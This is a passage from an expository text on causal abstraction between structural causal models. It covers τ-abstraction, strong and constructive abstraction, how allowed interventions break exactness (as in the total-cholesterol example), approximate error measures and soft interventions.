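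ω_τ(do(X=x)) = do(Y=y).

If no choice of Y and y gives that set, ω_τ is undefined for do(X=x).

"All the low-level states" means every combination of values, including combinations that the equations never produce. A dark room with both bulbs on counts. For the state map from (B₁, B₂, L) to (N, L), the rule gives:

| Low-level intervention | High-level states reached | ω_τ |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | all six | ∅ |
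| do(B₁=0) | N is 0 or 1, L is 0 or 1 | undefined |
| do(B₁=1) | N is 1 or 2, L is 0 or 1 | undefined |
| do(B₁=0, B₂=0) | N = 0, L is 0 or 1 | do(N=0) |
| do(B₁=0, B₂=1) | N = 1, L is 0 or 1 | do(N=1) |
| do(B₁=1, B₂=0) | N = 1, L is 0 or 1 | do(N=1) |
| do(L=1) | N is 0, 1 or 2, L = 1 | do(L=1) |
| do(B₁=0, L=1) | N is 0 or 1, L = 1 | undefined |

Removing one bulb rules out N = 2 but leaves two values open. A high-level hard intervention either fixes N or leaves all three values open, so none corresponds to removing one bulb. Of the 27 hard interventions on the room, ω_τ is defined for the 15 that set both bulbs or neither. It maps these 15 onto all 12 hard interventions on N and L.

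The order condition of the previous section now holds automatically. Setting more variables narrows the set of low-level states, which can only narrow the set of high-level states, so the corresponding high-level intervention fixes at least as much as before. Since τ is surjective, ω_τ always sends ∅ to ∅.

### τ-abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction

With ω_τ in hand, Beckers and Halpern define three relations, each stricter than the one before.

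M_H with allowed set I_H is a *τ-abstraction* of M_L with allowed set I_L if τ is surjective, some surjective τ_U satisfies the equation above with ω = ω_τ, and I_H = ω_τ(I_L). The modeller chooses I_L from the interventions for which ω_τ is defined, and that choice, together with τ, determines I_H.

In *strong abstraction*, τ determines both sets of allowed interventions. I_L must contain every low-level intervention for which ω_τ is defined, and their counterparts must include every hard intervention on the high-level model. Strong abstraction is therefore a relation between two systems of equations, with no allowed sets to specify.

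*Constructive abstraction* also requires that the low-level variables can be divided into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, so that τ determines each high-level variable from its own group alone. A further group may hold variables that are left out of the high-level model.

| Relation | Low-level allowed set | High-level allowed set | Intervention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or uniform transformation | chosen | chosen, as long as ω reaches all of it | chosen |
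| τ-abstraction | chosen where ω_τ is defined | the counterparts of the low-level set | ω_τ |
| Strong abstraction | everything for which ω_τ is defined | every hard intervention | ω_τ |
| Constructive abstraction | as for strong abstraction | every hard intervention | ω_τ, with separate groups |

The model of N and L is a constructive abstraction of the light-bulb model. Its groups are {B₁, B₂} and {L}, and the map τ_U given earlier works for all 15 interventions.

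In the election with 99 voters, only interventions on the two advertisements have been allowed so far, and the high-level model with three group totals is a τ-abstraction for that set. But ω_τ is defined for many more interventions. For example, setting all 33 votes in the first group so that 17 are in favour corresponds to do(G₁=17), where G₁ is the group's total. There are about 1.17 billion ways to pick the 17 voters, and each corresponds to the same high-level intervention. Setting the overall count to 60 corresponds to making the proposition pass.

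Setting one voter to yes has no high-level counterpart, because G₁ could still be anywhere from 1 to 33. Even fixing 32 of the 33 votes leaves two possible totals. The earlier remark that nobody could say what a single vote should correspond to now follows from the definition. Beckers and Halpern note that adding the interventions on whole groups makes the example a constructive abstraction. This requires the high-level context to record how many voters in each group would vote yes under each combination of advertisements.

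Moving from τ-abstraction to strong abstraction deals with small allowed sets. With only ∅ allowed, the map that reads the alarm off the smoke still yields a τ-abstraction, because it is surjective and a suitable τ_U exists, but it does not yield a strong one. Under that map, silencing the alarm with do(A=0) leaves all four high-level states possible, so its counterpart is ∅ and it should change nothing at the high level. But after an earthquake with no noise, it changes D = OR(NOT E, A) from 1 to 0.

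Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model agrees with the low-level one on all counterfactual questions about whole groups of variables if and only if the two models are equivalent, in their observable and counterfactual behaviour, to a pair related by constructive abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* describes constructive abstraction from the top down. Each high-level variable comes with its group of low-level variables, so a question about setting N translates into a question about setting B₁ and B₂. An exact transformation, by contrast, only translates particular low-level interventions upward.

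### Two counts that overlap

Beckers and Halpern think an abstraction can be useful without being a strong abstraction. They describe a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white, and someone who cares only about the number of black pixels in the upper half, UH, and the number in the left half, LH. Each count runs from 0 to 5,000. The halves share the upper-left quarter, which has 2,500 pixels, so the two counts can't differ by more than 2,500.

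Setting every pixel in the two halves, 7,500 in all, corresponds to setting UH and LH together, but no low-level intervention corresponds to setting UH alone. To match do(UH=5000), for example, a low-level intervention would have to leave LH free to take any value from 0 to 5,000, but LH is at least 2,500 once the upper half is entirely black. The model is therefore not a strong abstraction, though it may still be what a designer needs if some visual effect depends on both counts.

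Strictly, the example doesn't satisfy the definition of τ-abstraction either, because the standard definition of a model treats every pair of values as a high-level state, and τ maps no low-level state to (5000, 0). One has to exclude the impossible pairs from the high-level states. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock's causal models with constraints later allowed this kind of restriction.

Beckers and Halpern point out that a single count of the black pixels in both halves together gives a strong abstraction. That count loses the distinction between the halves, which separate counts for the upper-left, upper-right and lower-left quarters would keep. Those quarters share no pixels, so this model is a constructive abstraction, and one can recover UH and LH by adding the counts. Here the failure of strong abstraction usefully indicates that the variables overlap, and choosing variables that don't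 overlap fixes it.

### Whether strong abstractions are always constructive

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps given a few minor technical conditions. A small example shows that these conditions would have to be substantial.

Two metal balls, A and B, lie in two ovens, one in each. S is 0 if ball A is in the left oven and 1 if it is in the right one. T_A and T_B record whether each ball is hot, and each ball takes on the temperature of the oven it lies in:

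S = E₁; T_A = E₂ and T_B = E₃ if S = 0; T_A = E₃ and T_B = E₂ if S = 1,

where E₂ and E₃ are the settings of the left and right ovens. The high-level model records only whether the left-hand ball is hot and whether the right-hand ball is hot, with one exogenous variable for each.

To make the left-hand ball hot, one can put either ball A or ball B on the left and heat it. Heating ball A without fixing its position has no high-level counterpart. Swapping the balls correctly corresponds to ∅, because each ball takes on the temperature of its new oven. The two models agree on every intervention for which ω_τ is defined, and these cover every high-level intervention, so this is a strong abstraction. It isn't constructive, because each high-level variable depends on all three low-level ones.

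The same issue arises in descriptions of fluids. A physicist can follow every particle or record the density at every place. The density at a place depends on which particles are there at the time, so no fixed grouping of the particles yields it. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also gives examples of abstractions that are strong but not constructive.

Separate groups do not guarantee an abstraction either. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) gives an example that behaves like a chain in which X₁ determines X₂ and X₂ determines X₃. The state map puts X₁ and X₃ in one group and X₂ in the other. Changing X₁ then changes the second group, and changing X₂ changes the first, so no high-level model without loops can be a τ-abstraction. Xia and Bareinboim avoid this by ruling out groups in which one variable affects another through a variable outside the group.

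### What the derived set lets in and leaves out

With ω_τ, nobody can rescue a bad high-level model by picking a convenient intervention map. But the rule depends only on which states are possible. If an intervention leaves every high-level state possible, its high-level counterpart is ∅, even when it changes which state occurs.

The alarm example shows how this can exclude a sensible model. After do(E=0), smoke can still make D either 0 or 1, so the counterpart of do(E=0) is ∅. But in a context with an earthquake and no smoke, D is 1 if nobody intervenes and 0 after do(E=0). So the high-level model with the correct link from disaster to alarm is not a strong abstraction. Beckers and Halpern give two examples that fail in the same way, one about the energy of a falling object and one about overlapping ORs.

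The theorem about averages has the same problem, which they seem to have overlooked. They state that ω_τ is defined for exactly the interventions in that theorem, which set all the causes, all the effects or both, and they count the example as a constructive abstraction. But if W₁ and W₂ can be any real numbers, their mean can still be any real number after W₁ is set to 5. So ω_τ maps do(W₁=5) to ∅ even though the intervention usually changes the mean, and strong abstraction therefore fails. If every variable had a bounded range, setting W₁ would narrow the possible means, ω_τ would be undefined for the intervention, and strong abstraction would hold. It is odd that whether strong abstraction holds depends on whether the variables are bounded.

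Xia and Bareinboim avoid the difficulty by allowing a low-level intervention exactly when it sets whole groups, and they require the counterparts to cover every high-level intervention. If ω_τ is defined for any other intervention, they dismiss that intervention as contrived and safe to omit. For the alarm, this convention excludes do(E=0), which caused the failure, but also do(E=1), which has the counterpart do(D=1) and whose effect the high-level model predicts correctly. They suggest revising the groups if someone needs an excluded intervention.

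Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, but they think the weaker relations suit some applications better. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* reports that there is still no consensus on which notion fits which situation.

The light-bulb room shows why the variables alone cannot determine which interventions to allow. The model of N and L meets the strictest of these definitions, but its derived set includes do(B₁=1, B₂=1), which nobody in the room can carry out, and omits do(B₁=0), which any tenant can carry out.

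## How adding an intervention breaks an abstraction

If a tenant who has always taken out both bulbs together starts taking out one at a time, the model of N (how many bulbs are on) and L (whether the room is lit) stops being exact, even though the room has not changed. Taking options away from a tenant, however, never makes an exact model inexact.

### Why smaller sets are safe

Suppose M_Y with allowed set I_Y is an exact transformation of M_X with allowed set I_X, and ω is the intervention map. Take any subset J of I_X. Apply ω only to the members of J, and cut I_Y down to ω(J), the high-level interventions that J still reaches. All three conditions carry over:

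- the distributions match for every i in J, because they match for every i in I_X;
- ω reaches everything in ω(J), because ω(J) contains nothing else;
- ω preserves the order on J, because whether i ≤ j holds does not depend on what else the set contains.

The high-level set of interventions has to shrink too. For a tenant who never touches the bulbs, J = {∅}, and do(N=0) must be removed because no remaining low-level intervention corresponds to it. The same argument works for τ-abstraction, with the state map and the map on contexts unchanged. It doesn't work for strong abstraction, whose definition fixes both sets, but a strong abstraction restricted to fewer interventions is still a τ-abstraction.

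Each new intervention adds an equation that has to hold, and it may also conflict with interventions already in the set. In Example 8 of Rubenstein and colleagues, an allowed set containing ∅ and either do(X₂=0) or do(X₁=0, X₂=0) gives an exact transformation, but a set containing all three does not, because it breaks the order condition. Two allowed sets can therefore each give an exact transformation when their union does not, and testing interventions one at a time would miss the problem.

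More often a single new intervention is enough to break the relation, and this can happen in several ways.

### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines present the cholesterol case as a hypothetical in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), and Rubenstein and colleagues later retold it as medical history. In the example, researchers conclude from an observational study that high cholesterol causes heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that LDL causes the disease and HDL prevents it. The diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so their effects on heart disease differ.

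Some invented numbers show where the abstraction fails. Let HD be a heart disease score with the equation

HD = 0.5·LDL − 0.3·HDL + U,

where U varies from person to person and averages zero. Everyone starts with LDL = 3 and HDL = 1, so total cholesterol (TC) is 4 and the average score is 1.2. A diet that raises LDL to 4 brings the total to 5 and the average score to 1.7. A diet that raises HDL to 2 also brings the total to 5, but the average score falls to 0.9.

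No high-level model over TC and HD can be exact for both diets together with ∅. After either diet, TC is constant and HD still varies, so the only hard intervention that could match is do(TC=5). Both diets would have to share it, and it has only one result. (The variation in U matters here. If U were always 0, someone could map the first diet to do(TC=5, HD=1.7), as if the food acted on the heart directly. The map ω_τ derived from the state map would not permit this.)

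For a suitably restricted set of diets, though, an exact model exists:

| Allowed diets | High-level equation | Average HD at TC = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| change LDL, leave HDL at 1 | HD = 0.5·TC − 0.8 + U | 1.7 |
| change HDL, leave LDL at 3 | HD = 2.4 − 0.3·TC + U | 0.9 |
| keep three times as much LDL as HDL | HD = 0.3·TC + U | 1.5 |

All three models make the same predictions for the undisturbed population, but they make different predictions about the size, and even the direction, of the effect of raising total cholesterol. The third model also holds in a population where people's totals differ, provided everyone has LDL and HDL in the ratio 3:1. If a researcher tests only diets of one kind, every test will confirm the corresponding model, but a single diet of another kind will refute it.

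Jørgensen and colleagues point out that experimental protocols can implicitly restrict which actions count as carrying out an intervention. For example, a trial that gives every patient the same diet may be reported as raising total cholesterol, although it tested only one way of raising it.

### Ambiguous manipulations

Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation of a variable *ambiguous* when the variable's value does not determine the values of the underlying causes. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity comes from applying an inexact transformation to the underlying model.

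In Spirtes and Scheines's example, LDL and HDL are each Low or High, independently of each other, and total cholesterol is Medium when exactly one of them is High.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

The overall risk is about 0.48. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to Medium could lower the risk to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on the method. Among people whose total is Medium without intervention, the risk is about 0.61, because those with high LDL outnumber those with high HDL by 8 to 3.

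They consider several ways to answer what setting the total to Medium would do. One could report both possible risks, assign probabilities to the different ways of setting the total, or say that one can't tell. Reporting a single figure would be misleading, but a randomised trial would produce one, and its results wouldn't show how much that figure depended on how the total was set.

An abstraction can hold even when an intervention is ambiguous. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is Low, Medium or High. There are still two ways to reach Medium, but both give a risk of 0.3. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect *determinate*. The effect on Disease 1, another illness in the example, is not determinate. HDL causes Disease 1, with a risk of 0.9 when HDL is High and 0.2 when it is Low, so setting total cholesterol to Medium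 can produce either risk. In this version, a high-level model of total cholesterol and heart disease is a valid abstraction, but adding Disease 1 to the model makes it fail for the same set of interventions.

Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, treat a variable as *ill-defined* only relative to a set of variables, so total cholesterol can be ill-defined in one set and well-defined in another. They also show that an ill-defined variable can mislead people who never intervene. Suppose LDL causes a Disease 2, and a researcher records only the total and the two diseases. The diseases are independent, but they become dependent once the total is known. If a patient's total is high and Disease 1 is absent, high LDL becomes the more likely explanation, which makes Disease 2 more likely too. Two independent causes of a common effect would show the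 same pattern, so standard search algorithms return the two diseases as causes of high cholesterol.

### HDL today

Medical researchers have become much less confident that HDL prevents heart disease. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *HDL and cardiovascular disease*, report that high-dose niacin and drugs called CETP inhibitors raised HDL cholesterol substantially but failed to reduce cardiovascular disease. Studies of people with genetic variants that alter their HDL levels have not demonstrated a causal association either, although the 2025 review *A Comprehensive Review of the Genetics of Dyslipidemias* calls the genetic results mixed. Laboratory studies, however, have consistently found that HDL protects blood vessels.

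If HDL cholesterol has no effect, the −0.3 in the invented equation should be 0, but total cholesterol still fails as an abstraction. Raising it from 4 to 5 through LDL would then raise the average score from 1.5 to 2, while raising it through HDL would leave the score at 1.5. The abstraction fails if the two effects differ at all, even if they don't point in opposite directions.

HDL cholesterol may have the same defect as total cholesterol, which would make "raise HDL" ambiguous as well. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, another review from 2025, reports that CETP inhibitors can increase HDL particles of a kind associated with higher risk, and that niacin can increase harmful proteins that HDL carries. The genetics review describes a candidate for a better variable, HDL's capacity to take up cholesterol from cells. In one study, a higher capacity was associated with a 67% lower risk, while the usual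 HDL measurements showed no association with risk.

### An average that stays random

The cholesterol diets at least had an obvious high-level counterpart. Some interventions have none.

In the theorem about averages, every allowed intervention on the causes sets all of them. Take the earlier example with two causes, in which the means satisfy Ẑ = 3·Ŵ when there is no noise in the effects, and let W₁ and W₂ be independent fair coins. Now allow do(W₁=1), which leaves W₂ to its own equation:

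| Intervention | Mean of the causes, Ŵ | Mean of the effects, Ẑ |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0, ½ or 1, with probabilities ¼, ½, ¼ | 0, 1.5 or 3 |
| do(W₁=1) | ½ or 1, with probability ½ each | 1.5 or 3 |

After do(W₁=1) neither mean is constant, so no hard intervention on the means can match it, just as none could match the removal of a single bulb. ∅ can't match it either, because ∅ already corresponds to the undisturbed system, where Ŵ is 0 a quarter of the time. In general, adding an intervention to the allowed set breaks the abstraction if the intervention changes the distribution over the high-level variables but leaves all of them random.

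This failure is less serious than the one with cholesterol, where the equation linking total cholesterol to heart disease was wrong for the new diet. Here the high-level equation Ẑ = 3·Ŵ still holds after do(W₁=1), so anyone who measures Ŵ after the intervention can still predict Ẑ. But the high-level model has no hard intervention that describes the change in Ŵ.

Whether the abstraction breaks also depends on the distribution. If W₂ were certain to be 1, do(W₁=5) would make the mean exactly 3, and do(Ŵ=3) would match it. A uniform transformation would still fail, because it has to work for every distribution.

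### Interventions that the state map counts as nothing

The derived map ω_τ sends some interventions to ∅ even though they change the high-level variables, as it did with do(E=0) in the alarm example.

Beckers and Halpern describe an object with velocity V, height H and mass M, each with its own exogenous variable. The high-level model has only kinetic energy K = ½MV² and potential energy P = 9.81·MH, and treats the two as independent. The intervention do(M=2) fixes the mass, but a suitable velocity still gives any kinetic energy, and a suitable height any potential energy. All high-level states remain possible, so ω_τ maps do(M=2) to ∅.

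But setting the mass does change the energies. An object with V = H = M = 1 has K = 0.5 and P = 9.81, and after do(M=2) it has K = 1 and P = 19.62. The high-level model would have to produce both pairs of values in the same context, after the same null intervention.

Beckers and Halpern repair the example by disallowing interventions of the form do(M=m). Dropping only those that set the mass alone would not be enough, because do(V=1, M=2) would still be allowed. Its high-level counterpart is do(K=1), since the height can still be anything. In the high-level model do(K=1) leaves P at 9.81, while in the low-level model do(V=1, M=2) doubles P. The set they propose avoids this because it contains only ∅ and the interventions that fix velocity, height and mass together.

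It also excludes some harmless interventions. Stopping the object, do(V=0), corresponds to do(K=0) whatever the mass, and leaves P alone in both models. Likewise, putting it on the ground, do(H=0), corresponds to do(P=0) and leaves K alone. Setting the velocity to 2, however, makes K equal to 2M, which is still random if the mass is, just as the average was still random.

### Two outputs with a shared cause

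In their other example, three independent binary variables X₁, X₂ and X₃ determine Y₁ = OR(X₁, X₃) and Y₂ = OR(X₂, X₃), and the high-level model treats Y₁ and Y₂ as independent. For instance, X₁ could be a kitchen lamp, X₂ a hall lamp and X₃ a lamp in the doorway that lights both rooms. The high-level model records only whether each room is lit.

If someone turns off the doorway lamp, do(X₃=0), the other two lamps can still produce every combination of lit and dark rooms, so ω_τ maps this intervention to the empty intervention ∅. But if each lamp is independently on with probability 1/2, turning off the doorway lamp raises the probability that both rooms are dark from 1/8 to 1/4.

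Beckers and Halpern state that ω_τ is defined for every intervention in this model except do(X₁=0, X₂=0), and leave the check to the reader. By their definition, it is also undefined for do(X₁=0) alone and do(X₂=0) alone, so it is defined for 24 of the 27 interventions, not 26. When the kitchen lamp is out, only the doorway lamp can light the kitchen, and it also lights the hall. The kitchen therefore can't be lit while the hall is dark, but the other three combinations are possible. No high-level hard intervention allows exactly those three. The error doesn't affect their argument, which uses only ∅ and do(X₃=0).

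They repair this by allowing only interventions that include X₃ = 0. These nine interventions correspond one to one to the nine high-level interventions. However, ∅ is no longer allowed. The high-level model without any intervention now describes the rooms after somebody has removed the doorway lamp, so it gives the wrong probability for the rooms as they are. Rubenstein and colleagues objected to this kind of mismatch in their Example 7, where the order condition excluded it. The condition can't exclude it here because ∅ is missing from the low-level set.

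Another repair keeps ∅ and also allows do(X₁=1), do(X₂=1) and every intervention that determines both outputs, such as do(X₃=1). These 17 interventions map to seven of the nine high-level interventions, all except do(Y₁=0) and do(Y₂=0). This set can't be merged with the other one, because allowing ∅ requires the high-level context to record which rooms are lit with the doorway lamp in place, while allowing do(X₃=0) requires it to record which are lit without the lamp. The example has no largest safe set, so a modeller has to decide which questions to use the model for.

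### Shrinking the set or splitting the variables

Each of these failures has two kinds of exact repair. One can exclude the troublesome intervention or give the high-level model more detailed variables. (Tolerating some error is a further option.)

| Added intervention | Smaller allowed set | Finer variables |
|---|---|---|
| a diet that raises only LDL, when the others keep the 3:1 ratio | diets that keep the ratio | LDL and HDL |
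| do(W₁=1) | interventions that set all the causes | W₁ and the mean of the other causes |
| do(M=2) | ∅ and interventions that set V, H and M together | M, ½V² and 9.81·H |
| do(X₃=0) | interventions that include X₃ = 0 | X₁, X₂ and X₃ |

Shrinking the set of allowed interventions keeps the simple model, but someone has to be able to specify the smaller set. Only people who know about LDL and HDL can use a restriction like "diets that keep three times as much LDL as HDL". The researchers in Spirtes and Scheines's story did not know about LDL and HDL, so the list of allowed diets would have looked complete to them. Spirtes and Scheines point out that people who manipulate a total often don't know that their manipulation is ambiguous.

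Splitting the variables removes the need for such a restriction, but it requires more measurement. Casini and colleagues note that economists often have to work with aggregates such as gross domestic product or total imports, because statistical agencies don't publish data on the individual units. The splitting may also have to be repeated. Separating W₁ from the other causes deals with do(W₁=1), but do(W₂=1) then creates the same problem for the mean of the rest. If people can act on every cause separately, the high-level model ends up as detailed as the low-level one, as in the last row of the table.

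Splitting works better for energy. The new variables M, ½V² and 9.81·H each depend on a single low-level variable, so they cover separate interventions on mass, speed and height. They lose only the direction of motion, and multiplying M by each of the other two still gives the kinetic and potential energies.

Medicine has mostly split total cholesterol into separate variables. According to Patient Care Online (2026), the 2026 American guidelines set treatment targets for LDL cholesterol and for non-HDL cholesterol, which is total cholesterol minus HDL.

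### The coarsest variable that an allowed set permits

An equivalence relation on the low-level states determines how far one has to split. Let X be the low-level variables to be summarised, and T the outcome of interest. Call two states x and x′ of X equivalent for the allowed set I if, for every i in I, setting X to x and then doing i gives T the same distribution as setting X to x′ and then doing i. As before, the later intervention overrides the earlier one where they conflict. A high-level variable loses nothing relevant to T as long as it never gives the same value to states from different equivalence classes. The coarsest such variable has exactly one value for each class.

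Adding an intervention to I adds a condition that equivalent states must meet. The new partition is therefore either the same as the old one or a refinement of it, which splits some groups into smaller ones without merging any. A variable that is fine enough for the larger set of interventions is therefore also fine enough for the smaller set.

For the falling object, let T be the pair of energies. The states (V, H, M) = (1, 1, 1) and (½, ¼, 4) both have K = 0.5 and P = 9.81, so they are equivalent if the only intervention in I is ∅. They are no longer equivalent once do(M=2) is added to I, because this intervention gives the first object K = 1 and P = 19.62, and the second K = 0.25 and P = 4.905. In general, the energies after do(M=2) determine the speed and height, and the energies without it then determine the mass, except for an object at rest on the ground. Adding this one intervention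 therefore produces almost exactly the split in the table.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, use a partition of this kind to define what in an image causes a behaviour. They put two images in the same *causal class* if changing the picture to either one gives the behaviour the same probability. In effect, their allowed set contains exactly the replacements of the whole image. In their running example, a horizontal bar in the image makes the behaviour more likely. A hidden factor also makes the behaviour more likely and produces vertical bars. Drawing a vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour, so there are two causal classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

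They also define an *observational* partition, which groups images by how probable the behaviour is when someone merely sees the image. A vertical bar is evidence of the hidden factor, so this partition separates images with vertical bars from images without them. It is the finer partition even though observation involves no interventions. The refinement result doesn't cover this case, because it compares states that someone has set rather than states that someone has observed.

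Chalupka and colleagues prove that the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one, with exceptions only when numbers coincide exactly. An experimenter can therefore group images using passive data and then test one image from each group instead of every image. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by binning their values.

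*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), by the same authors, drops the assumption that the outcome is known in advance and groups the effects as well as the causes. It simulates 100 neurons, half of which respond to bars in an image. The other half are unaffected by the image but fire in a conspicuous rhythm half the time. An algorithm that clustered the recordings by similarity would divide them according to this rhythm. The paper's algorithm clusters them by how probable each recording is after each image, so the rhythm doesn't affect the grouping.

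The paper defines an intervention on the high-level cause as setting the image to any member of the chosen class. The choice of member doesn't matter, because all images in a class have the same effect by construction. Total cholesterol did not permit such a definition, because the effect depended on which combination of LDL and HDL a diet produced.

That guarantee covers only the interventions used to build the classes. In Xia and Bareinboim's alarm example, the alarm rings half the time whatever values someone sets for earthquake and smoke, so all four combinations fall into one causal class, and the coarsest variable for predicting the alarm is a constant. If an engineer can also disable the random flip, the alarm rings after an earthquake, smoke or both, and stays silent otherwise. The single class then splits in two, and the disaster variable D indicates which class a combination belongs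 to.

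## Weighted, approximate and soft interventions

Shrinking the allowed set and splitting the variables both restore exact agreement. We can also keep the coarse model and the intervention it gets wrong, and measure the model's error on that intervention. Each intervention can then be given a weight, instead of being either allowed or forbidden.

### The distance between the two routes

When intervening and then applying τ gives a different high-level state from translating the intervention first, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* measures how far apart the two routes end. Given a distance d between high-level states, the error of an intervention i in a context u is

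d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i))).

The distance between the two models is the largest such error over all contexts and allowed interventions, using the map of contexts τ_U that makes this largest error smallest. If this distance is at most α, the high-level model is a *τ-α approximate abstraction*. When α = 0, this is the same as τ-abstraction.

The main example in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* is a climate model that Chalupka and colleagues learned from wind and sea surface temperatures in the Pacific. One of its high-level states corresponds to El Niño, but the model's predictions only approximate the detailed outcomes. The paper holds that such approximation is normal in science.

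The modeller chooses the distance d. One researcher may give errors about height no weight, while another may care about little else. An error of 0.1 is therefore meaningless unless d is specified.

Abstraction can also magnify errors in the low-level model. Physicists can derive the ideal gas law by first assuming that molecules collide without friction, which approximates the low-level model, and then replacing kinetic energies with a temperature, which abstracts from it. If the first step introduces an error of at most α and the second is exact, the total error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies low-level errors. For example, suppose we measure low-level error by the largest error in any one variable, and each of 100 variables is off by 0.01. The result can be off by 1 if τ sums the variables, so k can be 100, but by at most 0.01 if τ averages them. If the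 exact abstraction comes first and the high-level model is then approximated with an error of at most α, the total error stays at most α.

For probabilistic models, the paper replaces the worst context with an average over contexts. Another option is to use the probability that the error reaches some serious level β. If the averaged distance is 0, the two models give the same distributions under every allowed intervention. The paper also states the converse, which is false. In the alarm example, the high-level model without a link from disaster to alarm matched every distribution, but in every context it gets the alarm wrong after at least one of do(E=0, S=0) and do(E=1, S=0). If a wrong alarm counts as an error of 1, the average error for at least one of these interventions is ½ or more, so the distance is above 0 and detects the missing link.

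### Rare ways of doing a common thing

Even when the error is averaged over contexts, the worst intervention still determines it. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* objects that people often use an abstraction specifically to ignore rare low-level cases. Someone who sets a room to 70 °F could in principle reach that mean by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody considers this. A heater with a fan will most likely spread the heat fairly evenly.

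The paper therefore adds an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability that each low-level intervention was used to carry out a given high-level intervention. The error of a high-level intervention is the average over the ways of carrying it out, and the distance between the models is the largest of these averages. This suits someone who chooses the thermostat setting but has no control over where the warm air goes. Every allowed way of carrying out the intervention must have a positive probability, so weighting can make its effect on the average very small but cannot exclude it.

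Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, average over the high-level interventions too. Let q be a probability distribution on the whole allowed set. The *abstraction error* is the expected discrepancy when i comes from q and u from the distribution over contexts:

error(q) = E[d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(u, ω(i)))].

Both models have the same contexts here, so the formula needs no τ_U. Saulus and colleagues remark that an error of 0 gives back exact transformation. This holds only if q gives every allowed intervention some weight, because errors of any size on an intervention with weight 0 don't affect the average.

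| Measure | Contexts | Low-level interventions with the same counterpart | Different high-level interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic distance | worst | worst | worst |
| Probabilistic distance | average | worst | worst |
| With an intervention distribution | average | average | worst |
| Abstraction error under q | average | average | average |

### What an average and a maximum each license

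Suppose a greenhouse has two halves with equal amounts of air. The high-level model has the mean temperature and the share of seedlings alive after a day, and it predicts that all of them survive at a mean of 20 °C. The distance is the difference between the predicted and actual shares. (A distance that looked only at the mean temperature would show no error at all.) The numbers are invented:

| Low-level intervention | Mean | Seedlings alive | Error | Weight |
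|---|---|---|---|---|
| both halves at 20 °C | 20 °C | 100% | 0 | 0.99 |
| one half at −10 °C, the other at 50 °C | 20 °C | 20% | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The expected error is 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 0.8 = 0.008, and the worst-case error is 0.8.

The figure of 0.008 is useful to a grower who heats many greenhouses and cares about total losses, provided that one heating in a hundred is uneven. It averages 99 exact predictions with one that is off by 80 percentage points, so no single prediction is off by 0.8 points. If a fraction p of heatings are uneven, the expected error is 0.8p. A batch of faulty fans that made half the heatings uneven would therefore raise the expected error to 0.4, and the high-level model has no variable that would reveal the change.

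The figure of 0.8 holds for any frequencies of the interventions, even ones chosen to make the model fail. It is the number to use when a single failure would be unacceptable. But it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs, and it still depends on the allowed set. Excluding uneven heating lowers it to 0, and allowing an intervention with a larger error raises it, even if nobody ever performs that intervention.

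Sampling estimates the average error well but is unreliable for finding the maximum. In a test of 100 heatings drawn with these weights, the chance that none is uneven is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and then the measured average and maximum errors are both 0. The expected error does limit the worst case if every intervention has weight at least w > 0, because the worst error is then at most the expected error divided by w. Here that limit is 0.008/0.01 = 0.8, which equals the worst-case error.

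The model with the lowest expected error can also differ from the one with the lowest worst-case error. Here, the expected error is lowest if the model keeps predicting 100% survival, but the worst-case error is lowest if it predicts 60%, which is wrong by 0.4 for either kind of heating.

Now suppose the model is also off by 0.1 whenever someone sets the mean to 5 °C, by whatever method. With an intervention distribution, the distance is 0.1, the larger of 0.008 and 0.1. If growers choose 20 °C nine times out of ten and 5 °C otherwise, the abstraction error is 0.9 · 0.008 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.0172. This average weights each intervention by how likely it is, which may not be the right basis. The interchange intervention accuracy that researchers report for neural networks is also an average over interventions.

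### Soft interventions

A distance is no use when an intervention has no high-level counterpart, because there is then no high-level result to compare with the low-level one. For example, removing a single bulb has no counterpart among the hard interventions on N (the number of bulbs that are on) and L (whether the room is lit).

*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends the allowed interventions at both levels to include soft ones. A *soft intervention* replaces a variable's equation with another that may use only the inputs the old one used. A hard intervention is the special case in which the new equation is a constant. Making the second bulb copy the first is not a soft intervention, because the first bulb is not an input to the second bulb's original equation.

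This gives removing a single bulb a high-level counterpart. Let the high-level context record both bulbs' coins, so that N = E₁ + E₂. Removing bulb 1 then corresponds to replacing this equation with N = E₂, and removing bulb 2 corresponds to replacing it with N = E₁. The earlier version of the model recorded only how many coins came up 1, which is not enough to determine N after a removal, because if exactly one coin came up 1, the remaining bulb could be on or off.

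A soft intervention can correspond to a hard one. In an example from Massidda and colleagues, the low-level model multiplies two integers and the high-level model records only whether each number is even. Doubling the second integer is a soft intervention because the doubled value still varies. That value is always even, so the doubling corresponds to the hard high-level intervention that sets "the second number is even" to true.

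### Why the old rule leaves the map ambiguous

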